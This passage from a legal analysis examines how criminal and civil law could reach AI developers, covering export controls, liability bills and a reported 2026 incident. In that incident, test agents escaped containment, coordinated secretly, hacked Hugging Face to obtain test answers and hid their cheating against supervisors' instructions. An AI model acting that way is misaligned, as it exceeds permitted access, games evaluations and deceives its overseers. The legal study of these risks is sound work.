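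The word "employment" is a further obstacle. A developer that publishes weights makes a dangerous means available, but the attacker employs it. This obstacle would not arise if the developer itself ran the model as an autonomous agent and the agent broke into hospital networks.

In *Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let a charge of risking a catastrophe proceed against the owner of a Philadelphia pier and the operator of a nightclub on it. The pier had collapsed into the Delaware River with the club on it, killing three women. Prosecutors alleged that the two men had kept the club open despite warnings, knowing the pier was failing. An executive who releases a model against a safety team's advice would have similar knowledge of the risk. But the collapse of a building is on the statutory list, and the two men were using the pier themselves. A court would probably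 reject the charge for published weights unless the legislature added AI models to the list.

### Supplying a tool made for crime

Other offences punish the supply of a tool, whatever the buyer does with it. Under 18 U.S.C. §2512, it is a crime to intentionally make, sell or possess a device that moves in interstate commerce while "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The seller need not know that any buyer plans to eavesdrop. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

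When Congress passed the statute in 1968, a Senate report gave examples of the devices it banned, such as a transmitter disguised as the olive in a martini. The statute bans such a device even if someone could find an innocent use for it, but it doesn't ban ordinary microphones just because spies use them. Prosecutors have also applied the statute to software. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored calls and messages on other people's phones, and a federal judge fined him $500,000.

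A legislature could copy this offence for AI by punishing anyone who supplies a model while having reason to know that its design makes it primarily useful for hacking or making weapons. But the words "primarily useful" would exclude nearly all the most capable models, because people mostly use them for lawful work. The offence would cover a small model trained only to write malicious code, but not a far more dangerous general-purpose model.

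The UK government took a similar approach to AI image generators in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The offence applies only to conduct after the provision comes into force, which may be later than the date Parliament passes the Act. The definition covers a general-purpose image model that someone has retrained for this purpose, but not the original model, even if some users misuse it.

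British law already prohibited making such images before the bill, so a developer risked committing an offence by testing whether its model would produce them. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check models for this. A law against possessing models with dangerous capabilities would need a similar exemption for capability evaluations, or it would discourage developers from finding out what their models can do.

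Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, an older British offence, depends less on what the tool is for. It covers supplying an article, including a program or data, while "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking offences. Read literally, this could apply to almost any popular coding model, since its developer knows that some of its many users will be criminals. A court would probably require something narrower, such as a belief that the particular copy supplied was likely to be used for crime.

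### What export law means by knowledge

US export rules restrict transfers of certain goods, software and technology to other countries. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, which use three different mental-state requirements.

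Civil penalties for export violations do not require knowledge. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, the Commerce Department can fine a violator $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An administrative judge once dismissed a charge against Iran Air over American signal generators sent from Germany to Iran, because officials had not shown that the airline knowingly broke the law. A senior Commerce official disagreed, and in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* the D.C. Circuit (1993) accepted that civil liability did not depend on knowledge. In a later suit brought by FedEx, the same court let Commerce apply this standard to aiding and abetting an export violation, according to JD Supra. A carrier can therefore face a civil penalty for helping with an export it did not know was illegal, although a criminal accomplice must intend to help.

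Some export rules apply only to people with "knowledge". For example, nobody may sell or transport an item knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. The definition of knowledge in 15 C.F.R. §772.1 includes "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Under that definition, officials can infer this awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts.

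The definition is broader for future events than the Model Penal Code's, which requires practical certainty. The broader definition also lists "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge", although the phrase usually sets a lower standard elsewhere.

Officials have begun to use the full definition of knowledge. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty and reached a civil settlement over exports to China, for a combined $140 million. The civil settlement relied on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, according to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025).

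Criminal liability requires a willful violation, which normally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

### The 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

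The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government believed a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The accusation was legally irrelevant because the government did not have to prove any mental state to impose a licence requirement.

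According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. §744.22, lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. §4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

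Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to confirm these authorities and explain the evidence. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

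Neither provision probably covers access to a hosted model, because a user who sends a prompt receives an answer but never sees the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules, and a pending bill that would give BIS power over such use. Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival could obtain some of a model's capabilities by training its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat the mere possibility of laborious extraction as a release.

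No court decided the issue. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Commerce had withdrawn the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and tell the government about malicious activity, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

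The letter would have made a later prosecution much easier. It named the models and stated that a licence was required, so Anthropic could not have claimed ignorance of either fact. Its best defence to a charge of willfulness would have been a sincere belief that hosted access is not an export. A developer that had received no such letter would have been much harder to prosecute, even if it knew its own model was just as dangerous.

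No standing export control now covers model weights. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list, but its successor did not enforce the rule. A new rule formally removed the entry on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It instead restricts remote access to advanced chips, using the same broad definition of knowledge. BIS could still try to control a particular model by sending another letter.

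### The existing offences and the invented developer

Suppose that the hypothetical developer had received no letter from BIS when it published its weights.

| Offence | What the developer must know or intend | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding the attack | Must know of the crime and intend to help | Not guilty |
| Reckless endangerment | Must be aware of a substantial, unjustifiable risk of death or serious injury | Could be guilty |
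| Risking catastrophe | Must be aware of such a risk of catastrophe from a "dangerous means" | Probably not guilty |
| An AI version of §2512 | Must know, or have reason to know, that the model's design makes it primarily useful for crime | Not guilty |
| Civil export violation | No mental state required | Not liable, because no licence was required |
| Criminal export violation | Must know that the export is unlawful | Not guilty |

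Reckless endangerment is the most plausible charge. The offence has no capability threshold, so a developer's mistaken belief that its model fell below a statutory one would not be a complete defence. But if the legislature had set that threshold to separate acceptable models from dangerous ones, the developer could argue that it sincerely believed its model was on the safe side, and so did not see the risk as substantial, or that the release was not a gross departure from how a law-abiding company would behave. Prosecutors would use the test results to rebut this. A conviction would bring only a misdemeanour sentence, which is light for a release that contributed to a biological attack.

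If the developer instead ran the model as a hosted service, and its staff saw the attacker's conversations and continued to serve him, it would be at much greater risk of a charge under §842(p) or a state facilitation law. This is because it would know about a particular person's plans.

Export law could also treat a hosted model more harshly than one with published weights. Harvard Law Review notes that the rules generally exempt software that is already widely available, so a developer that has published its weights may be outside them, while one that keeps its weights private could receive an order like Anthropic's. This serves safety poorly, because only the hosted model can be withdrawn. Publishing weights to escape such an order would carry a separate risk, because the export statute forbids acting "with intent to evade" its requirements.

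## Two US bills of 2026 with prison terms for AI developers

An AI model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers during an internal test. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) By early October, members of Congress had proposed two bills that could send people to prison over dangerous AI systems. Sponsors of both bills had pointed to the break-in.

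### The Hugging Face breach

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the company announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. The agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

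The news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, and that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Virtualization Review (2026) adds that OpenAI had relaxed its normal restrictions for the exercise. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no sign that they had altered its public models or data.

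OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright's law-firm article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A statute that punished only the release of dangerous models would not have covered the attack, however much OpenAI knew about the model's capabilities.

### Why the federal hacking statute fits poorly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. One of its offences covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information. Another covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". For the second offence, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant meant to get in, but only needs to prove recklessness about the damage.

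An appeals court applied an earlier version of the statute in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a program that copied itself from one computer to another and crashed machines around the country. He had not meant to do any damage, but the court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use.

OpenAI's case looks different because the test was supposed to stay inside a closed environment, so the staff who ran it apparently did not intend to access anyone else's computers.

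The most incriminating evidence is the agents' own messages. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. A prosecutor could use such messages from human employees to prove a guilty mind, and the company could be liable for what those employees did. But an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so any intent shown in its messages cannot be attributed to the company. The messages may even help OpenAI, because they suggest that its staff had told the agents not to cheat.

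Dickinson Wright points out that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This stops a company from denying responsibility for its software and works well for contracts and compensation, but it doesn't establish intent. A driver whose parked car rolls into a shop window may have to pay for the glass but has not intentionally broken it. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, prosecutors will probably struggle with AI agents for this reason and may turn to civil statutes, although federal authorities have said their existing powers are adequate.

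A company's legal position gets worse if its agents have escaped before. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a software registry, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. If OpenAI's staff had known in May that its agents were attacking outside systems, running another hacking test in July without much stronger containment would look reckless. Even then, the CFAA would be awkward to use, because it has no offence of recklessly letting software into someone else's computer.

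### Two civil suits against OpenAI

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute and unfair competition law, arguing that a company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming an AI. OpenAI is contesting the suit. According to Dickinson Wright, the company cites the technical report it published, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back for failing its safety standards.

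A recent California law, AB 316, should help LASST with part of its case. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". But AB 316 does not reduce what a plaintiff has to prove. The computer-crime statute generally requires knowing access, so OpenAI can still argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. A judge will have to distinguish this argument from the barred defense, which will sound much like it. LASST may also have to show that it can sue, because the computer-crime statute gives that right to owners and lessees of computers or data who have suffered a loss.

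Florida's civil suit names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and relies largely on consumer protection law. Attorney General Uthmeier wants a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, or offering it to minors in Florida. The complaint alleges that by late September, AI developers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of their products getting around guardrails, escaping test environments or evading monitoring.

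Consumer law mostly concerns whether a company's claims and practices were misleading or unfair, so Florida does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. Both suits were still open in early November 2026.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced a bill to close the gap in the hacking statute. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them. An operator would be liable under the CFAA for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, of the agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. Federal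 and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

The operator rule avoids the problem of intentional access, because the operator only has to know that it is running the agent. OpenAI knew that it was running its own test.

It is less clear who has to be reckless. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent causes damage recklessly, but American criminal law does not attribute mental states to software. A court could ask whether the operator was reckless in running the agent, or whether the agent did something that would be reckless if a person did it. Under the second test, a careful operator could be guilty because of what its agent did.

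Hawley's description suggests that an operator must have been reckless to be liable. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Courts would probably agree if the operator faced prison. Running an agent is usually innocent, so under the presumption in *X-Citement Video* the prosecution would have to prove that the operator had a guilty mind about whatever made it criminal.

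OpenAI was both operator and developer in the Hugging Face breach. The charge against it as an operator would depend on whether it had consciously disregarded a serious risk that the agents would escape. Prosecutors would point to the relaxed restrictions, and OpenAI would reply that it believed the environment was isolated. As a developer, OpenAI certainly had reason to know about the hacking capabilities, since it was measuring them. The dispute would be over whether its containment was a reasonable safeguard.

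### "Reason to know" and the hazardous waste cases

The developer rule resembles the one in *Dee*, the Aberdeen case, where the engineers had to know the general hazardous character of their chemicals. The phrase "hacking capabilities" describes in ordinary terms what an agent can do. As MeriTalk summarises the rule, a developer would not have to know that the Act existed, that its agent met some technical threshold, or that an attack was coming.

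But *Dee* required actual knowledge, and "reason to know" is a lower standard. Suppose a company builds a coding agent on another developer's model and never tests whether the agent can hack. Its staff sincerely think of it as a tool for fixing bugs. That belief would be a defence by analogy with *Dee*, but it might not be one under the bill if the model's developer had published results showing that the model could break into hardened systems.

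The phrase is unusual in the definition of a serious crime, but Congress also used it in the 1968 statute on eavesdropping devices. A court would therefore be unlikely to reject the standard just because it is low. The standard would also give a developer less reason to avoid testing.

Unlike the waste offences, the bill protects a developer whose safeguards were reasonable, even if it knew exactly how well its agent hacks. Most cases would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, because every leading model can now hack to some degree and its developer has reason to know it.

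"Reasonable" is a term from negligence law, yet Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or "face prison time". It is unclear from MeriTalk's summary whether a developer must also know that its safeguards are inadequate. In *Ruan*, the opioid case, the doctors had to know that they were prescribing without authorisation. By the same reasoning, a developer that sincerely trusted its safeguards would be innocent. But the drug statute uses the word "knowingly", while this bill apparently requires only reason to know. A court seems more likely to follow *Hanousek*, the case of the struck oil pipeline, and judge the safeguards by what a reasonable developer would have done. If the senators want to spare people who make ordinary misjudgements, they should require gross negligence.

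Juries would find the standard hard to apply. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that AI agents work so fast and do so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A jury might have to decide whether an imperfect AI monitor is a reasonable safeguard when nobody has a better one.

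Published weights are a harder case, because users can remove a model's refusals to hack. If a removable safeguard does not count as reasonable, nobody could publish the weights of an agent that hacks well without legal risk. If it does count, a developer could comply by adding refusals that it knows users will remove within a week. A sensible compromise would be to treat whoever removes the safeguards as the developer of a new agent, while still asking whether the original developer should have published the weights.

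Companies may try to shift some of their liability to customers by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can affect who ends up paying for the damage, but they cannot transfer a company's criminal liability.

### The politics of the Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley defends the bill by arguing that agents are products, and that companies that make products recklessly should answer for the harm. He expects developers to train more carefully if they know they will be liable. Krishnan reports that two Democrats at the hearing, Andy Kim and Richard Blumenthal, also thought voluntary measures inadequate. Blumenthal dismissed a "morally binding" White House safety pledge because companies could stop feeling bound by it.

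The comparison with products fits the bill's civil provisions better than its criminal ones. Manufacturers of faulty goods often pay damages but rarely face prosecution, and an Indiana jury acquitted Ford over the Pinto. Prison terms for executives would be a much bigger change than Hawley's "if you break it, you pay for it" principle suggests.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House. Many Republicans worry more about competition with China, and President Trump has argued that new restrictions could hold back American technology. These are objections to AI regulation in general. A liability rule restricts developers less than a licensing system would, since they could release any model if their safeguards were reasonable. Uncertainty about what counts as reasonable might still make smaller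 companies cautious.

Graham reported on October 1, 2026, that the senators had introduced the bill (*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It has not become law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a far broader bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

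The sponsors have defined superintelligence in more than one way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 announcement, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The wording affects what prosecutors could prove, because a developer is more likely to realise that its model matches people at many tasks than that it surpasses them in most domains.

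The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Casar has said the bill would also halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons.

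It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. The ban would cover internal deployment, so it could have applied to OpenAI's research model before any agent reached Hugging Face. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone had released the model or suffered harm.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the maximum sentence of 20 years applies to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who "recklessly violate" the law. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a hostile commentary, warns in its headline of 20 years in prison for AI engineers. This seems overstated for ordinary employees, but an independent engineer could face the full sentence.

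Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The federal ban on private nuclear weapons, 42 U.S.C. §2122, applies to people who "knowingly" take part in making or possessing one. The comparison is weaker on mental state, because a developer can train a model without knowing that it has a listed trait, whereas someone who builds an atomic bomb knows what they are making.

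### What the developer of a banned system would have to know

No court has interpreted the bill, so the results below are inferences from earlier cases. They also depend on a Tom's Guide report that the bill's criminal penalties apply to people who "recklessly violate" it.

| What the developer believed | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It saw no real risk that its model had a listed trait | Not guilty |
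| It saw a substantial risk of the trait and went ahead without good reason | Guilty |
| It knew what the model could do but had never heard of the Act | Guilty |
| It knew how far the model sped up research but did not think this counted as "greatly" | Uncertain |
| It honestly believed that the government had approved an advanced model with no banned trait | Probably not guilty |

*Rehaif*, the case of the former student with guns, is the best guide to whether a developer must know about the trait. The Supreme Court applied "knowingly violates" to the immigration status that barred Rehaif from having guns. By the same reasoning, "recklessly" would apply to the trait that puts a model in the banned class. A developer would have to be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its model had the trait, but would not have to know that it did. A company that wrote that it "cannot rule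 out" the trait would have admitted that it saw a risk.

The long prison term probably wouldn't raise the recklessness standard. In *Staples*, the severe penalty was a reason to require fuller knowledge because Congress had not specified any mental state. A court has much less freedom to do that when the statute uses the word "recklessly".

A developer also would not have to know that the law listed the trait. Under *International Minerals*, the acid case, violating a rule means doing what the rule forbids, whether or not the person has read it. *McFadden* leads to the same result, because knowing a substance's relevant features is enough. A developer could respond with Justice Stewart's argument that nobody can recklessly violate a law they have never heard of, but he made that argument in dissent, and a frontier AI company would struggle to make it convincingly.

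A disagreement over the word "greatly" is harder to classify. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A developer could know that figure and sincerely think that twice as fast did not count as "greatly". Prosecutors would call this a mistake about what the statute means, which is no excuse. The defence would call it a judgement about the model itself, like deciding whether two drugs are "substantially similar". With 20 years in prison at stake, a court might accept the defence's view or find the term too vague to enforce.

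Reason argues that the word "automate" leaves much less room for debate, and that the bill would therefore ban the leading laboratories' current AI. The sponsors support this reading by saying in their announcement that models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Tom's Guide notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but this is compatible with Reason's claim, which concerns only the most advanced ones. A court might read "automate" to mean taking over the whole research process, because otherwise a program that schedules experiments could qualify. Even so, a leading developer that had read the announcement would struggle to claim that it saw no risk.

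If the six listed traits were only examples, a developer would have to predict which other abilities "could lead to" superintelligence, and researchers disagree about that. In *Elias*, the cyanide case, the appeals court accepted a vague definition because specialists knew what was dangerous. No comparable expertise exists for predicting superintelligence, so a court would probably limit criminal liability to the traits on the list.

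The ban on possession also makes testing risky. A developer that tests a model and finds a listed trait then knows it possesses a banned system. Declining to test is no safer if the developer already suspects the trait, because recklessness is enough for liability. The bill would work better if it protected developers that promptly reported what they found. The sponsors say the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could offer a way to provide this protection.

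The hypothetical developer would fall outside the Hawley–Murphy bill, which covers hacking, not biology. It would be at serious risk of conviction under the Sanders–Casar bill if help with biological weapons is one of the six traits, as Casar's remarks suggest. Its mistaken belief about a capability threshold would help only if that belief led it to see no substantial risk of the trait, which is hard to believe given its own test results. It could also be guilty before publishing anything, from the day it recognised the risk and kept the weights.

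### Support, opposition and prospects

Sanders argues that a company racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. The Los Angeles Times reported that several employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement backing it that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another supporter, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

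Recklessness is a natural standard for people who believe that a single mistake could kill everyone. In their view, a legislature has good reason to punish developers who knowingly take that risk, without requiring proof that they were certain of the danger.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected that China would probably not stop developing advanced AI if the United States did. Gary Marcus, an AI expert and frequent critic of the industry, called a permanent, unilateral ban on research "too broad", though he found parts of the proposal "defensible". Both were responding to the early September announcement, when, according to Axios, the sponsors had not yet released the full text. The sponsors later announced that the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence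 abroad. That partly answers Castro's objection, but American developers would face the ban whether or not other countries agreed to one.

Trump opposes this approach. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The Senate version, S. 5493, remains in committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of both bills would probably have to reintroduce them. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would address only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that the existing bill uses that term only once and never defines it. A narrower crime would need a definition clear enough for a developer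 to recognise when it covered its own research.

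## Three proposals on liability for catastrophic harm

The two congressional bills would punish developers who were reckless or had reason to know what their systems could do. Three other texts from 2026 deal with liability after a catastrophe, and they differ on whether the developer's state of mind should matter. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would protect the developer from liability unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. A nonprofit's model bill would make the developer pay regardless of what it knew. The third proposes a crime that requires no proof of knowledge, although a company could escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

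### The existing rule: negligence

People injured in an attack can already sue the developer for negligence without proving that it knew of the dangerous capability. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a company that releases a model without carefully checking how criminals could misuse it. A criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that he could not have written without it, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company would plausibly be liable under existing law.

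The result could differ from state to state. Courts tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but an AI company would struggle to call a biological attack unforeseeable when the industry has warned of such attacks for years. Some courts, however, have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse because they thought lawsuits over it were socially undesirable. They might do the same for AI developers.

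Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI because it lets a court weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. He would strengthen it by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. That would help victims of a runaway agent more than victims of a user's attack, because in an attack the model may have worked exactly as designed.

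California nearly enacted a version of this standard. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm. Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, such as in a textbook. The state's attorney general, not the victims, would have enforced the duty.

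Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this focus could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### What Illinois SB 3444 would protect

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually known as SB 3444, would instead limit liability. A developer "shall not be held liable" for a critical harm if it did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause the harm and had published two safety documents. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing.

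A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model "caused or materially enabled". The harm counts only if it results from someone making or using a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, or if the model, acting without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

These definitions have odd consequences. If a careless release led to a biological attack that killed 99 people and did little other damage, the victims' families could sue for ordinary negligence. If the attack killed 100, the shield would apply, and the families could recover only if the developer had been reckless or worse. If a hacker used the model to black out a city, the shield would not apply, however many people died, because the hacker had directed the attack himself. There is no obvious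 reason to protect a developer more from lawsuits over a nerve agent than from lawsuits over a power cut.

The first document, a safety and security protocol, must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks and how it protects unreleased weights. The second is a transparency report, due at release, that summarises the test results. The developer may redact both to protect trade secrets or the model's security.

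Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill has no way of enforcing the safety plan. That is slightly too harsh, because a developer that broke its own protocol before release would lose the shield. But the developer chooses the protocol, so it could choose one that requires little. The bill also doesn't require the developer to follow the protocol after release. And a developer need not publish either document if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated.

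A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or by giving a federal agency access to test its models. Federal testing is the better safeguard because someone other than the developer would examine the model.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's failure to advance

OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Its representative told Illinois lawmakers that inconsistent state rules could create friction without making anyone much safer, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

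OpenAI's argument supports uniform safety rules much better than it supports a liability shield, because a company can follow the same safety rules everywhere and still pay for the harm it carelessly causes.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. The official history shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline several times before sending it back to the Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor instead signed SB 315, the audit and reporting law, which both companies had endorsed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

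### What it means to "recklessly cause" a user's attack

SB 3444 does not define "recklessly", but Illinois criminal law defines recklessness much as the Model Penal Code does. If a court used that definition, victims would have to show that the developer was aware of a serious risk that someone would use the model in such an attack, but not that it knew who would attack or when.

Illinois civil courts more often speak of "willful and wanton" conduct, which can be a looser standard. In *Schneiderman v. Interstate Transit Lines* (1946), the state's Supreme Court defined the term to include some failures to discover a danger that ordinary care would have revealed. If a court applied this definition to recklessness, the shield would give developers little protection, because one that carelessly skipped its tests might count as reckless.

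The word "cause" is also a problem. The bill distinguishes harm that a model "caused" from harm that it "materially enabled", but the exception for recklessness mentions only causing. A developer could therefore argue that it had at most recklessly enabled the attack, and that the attacker caused it. If that argument succeeded, a developer could publish a model it knew to be extremely dangerous and keep the shield. Victims would answer that the definition of critical harm already includes harm that a model materially enables, so recklessly causing a critical harm must include recklessly enabling one. Victims have the better argument, because otherwise the exception would almost never apply to weapons attacks, which are half of what the bill covers. A legislature could settle this by adding "or enabled" to the exception.

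Even then, the developer could defend the release as a justified risk and cite its published protocol as evidence that it had acted as a responsible company would. But if the protocol required further tests after a worrying result and the developer skipped them, the protocol would help the victims.

Anat Lior, a law professor whom Munis interviewed, says that the law does not usually require proof of fault when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Proving recklessness would be easier than she suggests if the developer had recorded alarming test results. It would be much harder if the developer had never run the tests, so the shield would increase the incentive not to run them.

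### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that any state could adopt. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, and would make developers pay for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The bill uses the same training threshold as SB 3444, 10^26 operations, but covers only general-purpose models capable of causing a catastrophe.

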